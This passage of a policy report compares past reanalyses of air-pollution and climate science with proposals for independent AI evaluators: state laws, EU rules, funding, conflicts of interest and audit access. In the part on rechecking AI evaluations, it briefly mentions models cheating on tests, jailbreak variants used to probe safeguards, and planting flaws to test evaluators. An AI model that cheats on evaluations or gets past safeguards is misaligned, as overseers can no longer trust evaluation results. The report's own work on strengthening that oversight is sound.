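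The reanalysis largely ruled out fraud and careless arithmetic. It was less able to rule out some unmeasured difference between polluted and clean cities, because it mostly reused the same people's records. New data were more useful for that. In 2017 another Harvard group also found in Medicare records that particles raised death rates, even below the legal limit, as Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports.

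None of this ended the demand for the raw data. A House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data in 2013. The House also passed several bills to stop the agency from relying on data that outsiders couldn't check, but the Senate passed none of them. The reanalysis gave the EPA good evidence that the studies were sound, but it couldn't satisfy people who wanted to check the data themselves or who objected mainly to the cost of the limits.

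### Who pays for the Health Effects Institute

The EPA and the motor industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980, with the former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox as its first chairman. As of 2000, it typically got half its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines. With joint funding, a sponsor that wants a slanted result has to reckon with another that may want the opposite. This arrangement gives less protection to research that neither sponsor wants, because HEI consults both when it decides what to study.

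HEI also separates the people who commission research from those who judge it. According to the grants database HigherGov, a research committee invites proposals, selects studies and oversees them. A review committee then examines each finished report and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. Someone who chose a study and spent years supervising it may be reluctant to admit it failed. No one sat on both committees in 2025.

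HEI's finances have become less balanced. The table uses the accounts in the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025*.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air-pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Overall deficit | $2.2 million | $2.5 million |

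If all the industry money went to the main programme, industry's share of the two sponsors' funding rose from 55% to 70%. The EPA's total payments increased, but the extra money was for a separate programme, mostly on oil and gas production. HEI covered its deficits from its reserves, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years.

In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI $15 million for the period to August 2030. That averages $3 million a year, more than HEI received for the main programme in the year to June 2025 but less than in the year before. If industry keeps paying at the same rate, it will still provide nearly two-thirds of the two sponsors' combined funding. The grant comes from the EPA office that writes air-pollution rules, and the agency has been closing its separate research office. The EPA cancelled hundreds of other grants in 2025, so this one is not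 guaranteed.

### A rule against confidential data

In April 2018 the EPA proposed a rule on the data behind its regulations. The final version, *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), came out two weeks before President Trump left office. When studies of how a pollutant's dose affects health were central to a major regulation, the rule required the agency to give "greater consideration" to those with enough data available for outsiders to check the results independently.

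The rule covered old studies whenever the EPA used them in new regulations. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Downfall of the “Secret Science” Rule* argues that the rule would have discouraged the agency from relying on the Six Cities and Cancer Society studies. EPA staff would have had to either justify using them and then give them less weight, or ask the administrator for an exemption that opponents could challenge in court.

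Supporters had a reasonable general argument. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA's Transparency Rule* points out that many published findings fail to replicate. Scientists at the drug company Amgen, for example, could reproduce only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. The institute, which also published Arnett's paper, thinks an audit by someone motivated to find mistakes is better than ordinary peer review. It adds that the EPA funds much of the research the agency relies on, and has given HEI and five university departments more than $210 million since 1999 to study particles. The EPA stressed that the rule excluded no study outright, and it accepted restricted access as an alternative to publishing personal data.

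These are good reasons to let qualified people check the data, which HEI had already shown how to do. They are weaker reasons for the rule itself, because the quality of data doesn't depend on whether it is public. Between two equally well-designed studies, the EPA would have had to favour the one with open data, even if no outside team had ever looked at that data. The rule also put old studies at a disadvantage, since researchers can't ask participants who have died to release their records.

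The institute's best example is James Enstrom, a retired researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who obtained some of the Cancer Society data. In comments supporting the proposed rule, Enstrom (2018) cited his own reanalysis, which found "no robust relationship" between fine particles and deaths. Researchers from the earlier studies, including Krewski, replied that he had used a shorter follow-up and cruder estimates of exposure. Such disagreement is normal in science, but it shows why HEI agreed on a plan in advance, because someone who already has the data can try many analyses and report the most convenient one.

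The rule lasted less than a month. The EPA had called it internal housekeeping, which let the agency skip some legal steps. On 27 January 2021 Judge Brian Morris ruled that it was a substantive decision about how to weigh evidence and could not take effect immediately. The new Biden administration then asked him to cancel the rule, and he did so on 1 February (U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2021).

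Morris decided only that the EPA had used the wrong legal authority, so a future administrator could try again under one of the environmental laws. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to publish the data behind influential scientific findings, with an exception for sensitive personal information. Officials can also leave the science alone and change how they use it. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA decided to stop putting a monetary value on the health benefits of its air-pollution limits. No reanalysis of the Six Cities data could prevent that, because the decision doesn't depend on whether the study was right.

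### The Himalayan glacier error

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments and does little research of its own. Volunteer scientists write each report from published work. They invite other experts to comment on the first draft, then invite both experts and governments to comment on the second. Authors must respond to every comment, and review editors check that each one has been dealt with properly. The panel received about 90,000 comments on the drafts of its 2007 assessment.

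The volume on the effects of climate change included a claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. This was badly wrong, because glaciers that thick could not melt so quickly. The date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an interview with one glaciologist. A Russian scientist had earlier given a date of 2350 for a large loss of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, so somebody may also have miscopied 2350 as 2035.

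The authors should have noticed the error from the next sentence, which predicted that the glaciers' total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. The glaciers could not shrink to that size and also disappear by the same year. The 500,000 figure was also about 15 times the real area for the Himalayas.

One reviewer pointed out this contradiction. Another suggested papers indicating that some glaciers in the region were growing, and the authors replied that they could not get hold of them. Japan's government asked how certain the claim was. The review editors should have insisted on better answers, but the date stayed in. Glaciologists had written a much more careful account of glaciers for another volume of the same assessment, and better contact between the two groups would probably have prevented the mistake.

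When an Indian government paper questioned the alarm about the glaciers in November 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the panel admitted that the 2035 claim was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The error did not affect the main conclusions about warming or appear in the summary for policymakers. But opponents could now cite a real mistake, and Pachauri's response had made the panel look unwilling to listen to criticism.

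### The 2010 review and government approval

The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The review committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010. It judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that authors had too many comments to handle and that review editors did not always use their authority. It recommended that editors identify the most important comments and make sure authors answered them fully. It also noted that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy.

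Over the next two years the panel adopted many of the recommendations. It introduced a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors, clarified the editors' duties, and limited future chairs to one term. Its new guidance said that newspapers and magazines are generally not valid scientific sources. Authors can still cite reports from campaign groups, but they must assess the quality of those reports. The panel also created an executive committee to act between full meetings, but did not include the independent outside members that Shapiro's committee had wanted.

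The reforms could not make the reviewers' task much smaller. The 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change alone drew more than 78,000 comments. The panel publishes the comments with the authors' responses, so outsiders can find an objection that the authors dismissed, though they usually have to know where to look.

Government delegates approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line, normally by consensus, while the scientists make sure it stays consistent with the full report. A government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss the summary later. But delegates can remove findings they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income, although the material remained in the longer report. Line-by-line approval didn't prevent the glacier error because the error was in one of the long chapters, which delegates accept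 as a whole.

An AI company that reviews a draft evaluation is in a similar position to those governments. It may correct mistakes, and it will find the published verdict harder to reject, but it also has a reason to soften the wording. The IPCC limits this risk by publishing the scientists' full report.

### What comments and reanalysis can catch

Reviewers who comment on a text can catch different mistakes from people who reanalyse the data.

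| Problem | Comment on the text | Reanalysis of the data |
|---|---|---|
| A cited source doesn't support the claim | Yes, if the reviewer reads the source | Usually not examined |
| The conclusion goes beyond the results | Often | Sometimes |
| Someone coded the data wrongly or left out cases | Rarely | Usually |
| The result depends on one choice of method | The reviewer can suspect it | The reanalyst can measure it |
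| The original measurements were bad | The reviewer can suspect it | Only if there are other measurements to compare |

A careful reader with a library could have caught the glacier error without new data, by tracing the date to a magazine interview. After the error became public, the Netherlands' environmental assessment agency similarly traced the basis for the 2007 report's main conclusions on regional effects. It found no errors that undermined them, though it thought the authors had explained some of them poorly.

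The Health Effects Institute (HEI) recounts that in 2002, two years after the Six Cities reanalysis, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems with a type of statistical model that many studies had used to compare daily pollution with daily deaths. One was that the standard software stopped calculating before it had reached an accurate answer. In a large American study that HEI had funded, the estimated rise in deaths for a given increase in particles fell by about half, from 0.41% to 0.21%, when the researchers used a different method. Reviewers had little chance of noticing the problem, however carefully they read, because the papers described their methods correctly.

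Reviewers often miss more visible problems too. In an experiment published in 1998, editors of the *British Medical Journal* put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to several hundred reviewers. Those who replied spotted two on average. This supports the Competitive Enterprise Institute's low opinion of ordinary peer review, but it doesn't show that every study needs a full reanalysis. The Six Cities reanalysis took more than three years, which was worthwhile for a regulation costing billions but would be excessive for most papers.

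### Reanalysing an AI evaluation

AI evaluations could have both kinds of mistake. A report might wrongly conclude that a model is safe because the model failed a few tests, and a reader could notice that error. A report might also give a hacking score that is too low because a faulty program marked successful attacks as failures. Nobody could discover that error from the published text.

The cheapest useful reanalysis would be to mark the original results again. A second team would need the questions, the marking instructions and the complete record of what the model did. It could then look for faulty marking, cheating, and attempts that failed because a tool broke. The team would not need access to the model, so the developer couldn't prevent the check by withdrawing access. But the first evaluator would have to keep the records and have a contract that let it share them.

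Running the test again requires much more. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model, its instructions, safeguards and settings, and the second team would need the same tools and enough computing power. Even then, the scores would probably differ, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing each of 100 tasks. Two runs could differ by as much as 14 percentage points by chance. If each team ran every task ten times, that margin would fall to about four points. The teams should agree in advance how large a gap would count as a contradiction.

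Testing other methods, as Krewski did, would be especially valuable for AI, because a model's score can depend heavily on how testers use it. A second team could give the model better tools or more attempts, or vary a jailbreak to see whether the safeguards still worked. That evidence was missing in the dispute over Fable 5. Reasonable analyses also gave quite different answers when METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. To check that estimate, a second team would need the confidential evidence as well as the public benchmark scores.

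HEI's agreement on the medical data is a good starting point for the terms of access. A second team could work on a secure system and publish its methods and conclusions without taking dangerous test questions or trade secrets off it. The developer could answer questions and publish a reply without choosing the team or controlling the analysis. HEI's requirement that the second team return or destroy its data would need changing, though, because it could make any later check impossible if the developer has the only copy of an old model. Someone independent would have to keep the test records, and the developer would have to promise not to delete the model for a fixed period.

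Speed is a bigger problem. The 30 days the federal testing scheme allows might be enough to rescore the results or repeat a few important tests, but a fuller reanalysis would usually finish after the release. It could still lead to tighter safeguards or correct the method before evaluators used it on the next model, though by then people might already have misused the released model.

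## Rules written and proposed for AI evaluators

The Six Cities reanalysis went smoothly partly because everyone had first signed an agreement on data access. Illinois and California have the most detailed American rules on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to give a second team that kind of access. Their laws mostly regulate who may do the first evaluation, how a company may pay for it and what the report must contain. Federal bills and expert proposals go further, but none of them is law.

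| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | The state can designate IVOs, but nobody has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; registry due by January 2029 | Only registered auditors may check compliance with state law on AI |
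| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | A pilot scheme with up to five IVOs |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Experts can alert the European Commission to risks; companies that sign use external evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before a House committee | Federally licensed IVOs would assess the largest developers every six months |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | CAISI would license IVOs, which would be largely immune from lawsuits |

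The Illinois audit applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. But the auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly requires writing a safety framework and following it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

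US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a draft in June, then turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no progress since the bill went to committee on 23 July. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

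### Who publishes the findings

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a developer to publish its auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, even if it is unfavorable. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The report must name the audit team, explain the method and disclose conflicts of interest.

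But the developer makes the redactions, and the law doesn't give the auditor the right to object to them publicly, which METR has under its terms with Anthropic. State officials may also have trouble checking the redactions. The law firm Cooley (2026) writes that developers must give the audit report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, but the law entitles both only to a redacted copy. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but they didn't explain how.

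In California, AB 1405 requires auditors to give their reports to the company they audited, but nobody has to publish them (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Under SB 813, an independent verification organization must report to the state every year on its methods, governance and funding, but not on the results of its evaluations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Outsiders will be able to compare evaluators' stated methods but not their findings.

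Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also promise not to sue these evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

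Kalkar and colleagues would set rules for who sees each part of a report. The company, an oversight body, and any regulator or court that had to act on the report would receive all of it. The public would get a statement of the evaluation's scope, result and limitations, along with anonymous statistics from many evaluations. The company would no longer decide what to redact, but the public would probably see less evidence than METR now publishes about Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra's objection to private verdicts would apply here too, since researchers couldn't examine the reasoning behind a pass.

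The same proposal would require evaluators to record their questions, their methods and the evidence they need before testing starts, then document and justify any changes. Like the EU's register of pesticide studies, this would leave a record of dropped questions, but only people allowed to read the plan would see that record.

### Access disputes and missing evidence

Illinois gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but the law names nobody to settle disputes over what is necessary. If a developer fails to have the audit done, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law doesn't list refusing to hand over a document as a separate violation, and even if a court treated it as one, the penalty would be far less than the cost of a delayed release. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up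 to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), so a violation lasting six months could cost about $180 million.

Illinois also lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and stop them from copying, keeping or removing materials. These limits make leaks less likely but would make it hard for a second evaluator to recheck the first one's work.

Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator to make binding decisions about access. The evaluator would explain why it needed the material, and the company could offer an alternative, such as a different dataset. If they couldn't agree, the arbitrator, rather than the company, would decide whether the alternative was good enough. The arbitrator would need a short deadline, because a company could otherwise use up most of a 30-day testing period by arguing.

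The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. The company can challenge the fine in court. These powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so an evaluator hired by a developer can't use them.

Sometimes an evaluator won't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. The Illinois report must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the law, and the law doesn't mention cases where the auditor can't tell. AB 1405 handles this better by requiring auditors to disclose "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". Kalkar and colleagues would go further and make "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

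A finding of insufficient evidence is a good response to a company that restricts access and then announces that experts found little. But if the company can release its model after that finding and not after a fail, it has a reason to withhold evidence that would lead to a fail. A regulator could prevent this by treating insufficient evidence as a fail until the company supplies the missing evidence.

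Companies also need a way to challenge a mistaken finding. In the same proposal, a company could fix a problem and have the evaluator test the system again, or dispute the finding on technical grounds. Evaluators who had no part in the original work would review the dispute, and the body that manages the evaluation fund, not the company, would choose them. Any remaining disagreement would stay on the record.

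### Jobs, shares and removal from office

AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Individual auditors can't "seek, solicit, negotiate for, or accept employment" with a company while auditing it. That would have ruled out the job talks between Anthropic and a member of METR's team last autumn, if the law had covered the assessment. An audit firm also can't assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, or audit a system it helped build.

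An auditor can still accept a job the day after the audit ends. Earlier versions of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months, according to CalMatters' record of the amendments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting periods for people moving in either direction between auditing and the industry. These would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they would also make auditing less attractive to people with highly paid alternatives.

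AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from its conflict-of-interest rules if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards are demanding, but complaints about their firms go to California's accountancy board, which specializes in accounting rather than AI.

Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, for example, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic, but it could audit OpenAI, because the ban doesn't cover shares owned by a competitor. The law also doesn't expressly bar audit team members from owning shares in the developer, though the audit report must disclose their conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum's stricter standard, AEF-1, would exclude anyone who holds shares in the company being evaluated, or whose immediate family does, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

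None of these rules stops an official from punishing an evaluator for an unwelcome verdict. Under SB 813, California must consider several grounds for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, including conflicts of interest and "conduct that reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of the organisation. An official could stretch that wording beyond real misconduct to cover a controversial finding. SB 813 leaves the procedure for suspension to the state, but AB 1405 at least guarantees registered auditors written notice and "a reasonable opportunity to cure or contest the removal".

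Federal licences could be vulnerable in the same way. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to show independence from the AI industry, and they could have their licences revoked if they lost that independence. A strict official could treat a past job at an AI laboratory as disqualifying, much as the White House reportedly did with Collin Burns at CAISI.

The people who supervise evaluators also need protection from dismissal. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have created a separate commission for this work. The final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary in the Commerce Department would issue the licences. The department changed CAISI's leadership repeatedly in 2026.

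Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government might be safer, and borrow much of their design from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the auditors of American public companies. But the PCAOB has little protection from politics. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on removing its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, dismissed its chair in 2021, and another chair left at the commission's request in 2025. An AI oversight body with the same legal structure would be open to the same pressure.

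The EU's scientific panel can have up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests and "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone". If they suspect that a model poses a serious risk, they can send the European Commission a formal alert, which may lead to an official evaluation. But the Commission selects the experts for renewable two-year terms, so a member who wants to stay has a reason not to annoy it. The Commission can also decide not to act on an alert.

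### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

California and Illinois both keep the issuer-pays system. An IVO in California can charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", and neither state lets payment depend on the result. The payment rule stops a company from openly paying for a pass, but doesn't stop it from choosing a lenient evaluator or replacing a strict one the following year, as Gujarat's plants could before the experiment.

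A favourable verdict can be valuable even where evaluation is voluntary. SB 813 makes an audit that follows the designated standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. Connecticut's pilot similarly offers "evidentiary support" in civil cases to companies that pass, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to buy an evaluation, and a stronger reason to shop around for a good result.

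Kalkar and colleagues would replace this market with a compulsory fund:

- Developers would pay in advance, with fees based on how much work their systems required.
- Evaluators would submit plans, and a committee with fixed terms would choose among those with the right skills and security, either by rotation or by competition.
- A company could object to an evaluator only because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications.
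- Evaluators would get paid for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a pass or for finding more failures.

They would also ban evaluators from selling advice on how to fix problems to the companies they judge. Otherwise an evaluator might find fewer faults to win consulting work, or more so that it could charge for repairing them.

The fund is the closest proposal to the rules tested in Gujarat, except that a committee would select evaluators instead of assigning them at random. This would let the committee match evaluators to difficult work, which makes sense, but it would also let the committee favour people who don't cause trouble. Random selection among all qualified bidders would reduce that risk.

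The fund would also need protection from officials. Kalkar and colleagues would have a public body approve its budget, which makes sense when companies are legally obliged to pay, but that body could cut the budget after an unwelcome finding. They mention another possible model, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million for the board's first six years into a trust and can't take it back, although the board depends on Meta for further funding. An AI fund that held several years of fees in advance would also be hard to defund quickly.

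### Checking the evaluators' work

Neither California nor Illinois requires anyone to repeat an AI evaluation. California's AB 1405 makes auditors keep their supporting documents for ten years, and the state can obtain information when it investigates a complaint. But few outsiders will be able to make an informed complaint, because they won't have seen the report. Connecticut will have a policy institute evaluate its pilot (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The evaluation could reveal weaknesses in the scheme before the state expands it.

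The oversight body that Kalkar and colleagues propose would inspect a random selection of evaluations, as well as evaluations that were especially important or drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, an evaluator could not get new work until the body had reviewed its designation.

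They also suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, where examiners sometimes receive test samples mixed in with their real cases. For AI, researchers could plant a known flaw in a model and see whether an evaluator found it. This would be especially useful because the researchers would know the right answer, whereas honest evaluators can disagree about a real model. However, the evaluator would have to believe the model was a real case, which would be hard to arrange if they worked inside a developer.

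AEF-1 sets conditions for AI evaluations. Adan and colleagues describe its main requirements as enough technical access, enough computing power and time, freedom to choose methods and present results, and openness about how the work was done. Evaluators should at least be able to put their own questions to the model freely, and ideally to examine its internal workings. These conditions can help readers spot a rushed or restricted test. But Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 covers one evaluation at a time and doesn't address whether the evaluator can count on the same access next year.

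Brundage and colleagues propose labeling each audit with one of four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They recommend that audits of the leading developers reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

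The labels would make it harder for a company to present a brief test as a thorough audit, though auditors at the first level would still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Several of the proposal's authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce. Kalkar and her co-authors also come from organisations in the evaluation field. Their experience is useful, but their organisations could gain work if governments required more evaluations.

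Secret government tests need a different kind of check. The Federation of American Scientists paper proposes using federally funded research centres. These already have secure facilities, so they could catch a badly designed hacking test without publishing it. The paper acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources. Federal agencies would also keep the final decision, and could overrule a centre without the public finding out.

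### Immunity from lawsuits

The Great American AI Act draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This immunity would remove most of the pressure developers can exert by threatening costly lawsuits.

It would also protect careless evaluators. If an IVO passed a dangerous model after skipping half the tests, people harmed by the model might be unable to sue it unless they could prove that it had acted willfully. Where companies choose and pay their evaluators, this would reduce an evaluator's legal risk from a false pass but leave the financial incentive to give one. Brundage and colleagues prefer limited protection for work done in good faith and to established standards, partly to avoid a gap in liability. Another approach would stop developers from suing over honest findings but still let injured people sue for negligence.

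### Objections to licensed evaluators

Critics of these schemes often object first to their cost. California's government estimated that an early version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That is a lot for a registry, but little compared with what frontier developers earn. Smaller businesses that use AI might find audits harder to afford, which is a good reason to require audits only for systems that could do serious harm.

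Delay is a bigger concern for developers. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months. An audit every six months wouldn't delay these releases, but a laboratory could release about three models between audits. Requiring a full evaluation before each release would catch more problems but take more time. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors periodically study slow-changing matters, such as management, and carry out extra reviews after major releases or incidents. Americans may accept some delay. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

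There may also be too few evaluators. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about 27 person-weeks. Suppose six companies each needed two audits a year, and each audit covered five questions of similar difficulty. That work would require about 36 full-time specialists, plus seven more if other teams repeated a fifth of it. Governments and foundations could probably fund that many people, but the companies are trying to hire the same specialists.

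The EU's code allows for this shortage by letting a company go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it searches properly and can't find one, though it must take the extra uncertainty into account. This is practical, but it gives companies a reason to define "qualified" narrowly. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of their fund to train new evaluators and help new organisations start. They also worry that existing evaluators and developers' staff have friends in common and similar views about AI risk, so recruiting from the same circles would not add much independence.

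The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards. It warned that a registry without such standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition replied that audited accounts give the public confidence in businesses, and that registered AI auditors could do the same. The Chamber has the better argument about tests of dangerous abilities, where experts still disagree about what a score means. Its argument is weaker for simpler questions that auditors can already answer, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised. Kalkar and colleagues would start with requirements that evaluators can check now and add others as methods improve.

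Companies also worry that an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or information useful to attackers. Security checks, controlled computer systems and the threat of losing a licence would reduce this risk, but giving more people access always adds some. Cooley also warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Exposing problems to regulators is one of the purposes of an audit, so this is a weak reason to avoid one. But a company that fears lawsuits may write less down or send sensitive work through its lawyers, leaving the auditor less to examine.

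Some politicians would rather the government judged models itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced another bill on testing before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A government laboratory doesn't need to win clients, can use classified information, and answers to elected officials.

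Government officials can pressure a public evaluator, as they apparently did when they told CAISI to pause its public reports. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move quickly enough. Using both public and private evaluators would make it harder for either a company or a minister to control every verdict. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated such combinations at least as highly as private evaluators alone for catching real harms.

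Kalkar and colleagues would have regulators and courts decide what to do when evaluators find a problem or disagree, under rules written by legislators. Developers are already trying to influence those rules. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill. By Kalkar and colleagues' account, the bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It would give the government no power to delay a model if an evaluator found a serious but less immediate danger.
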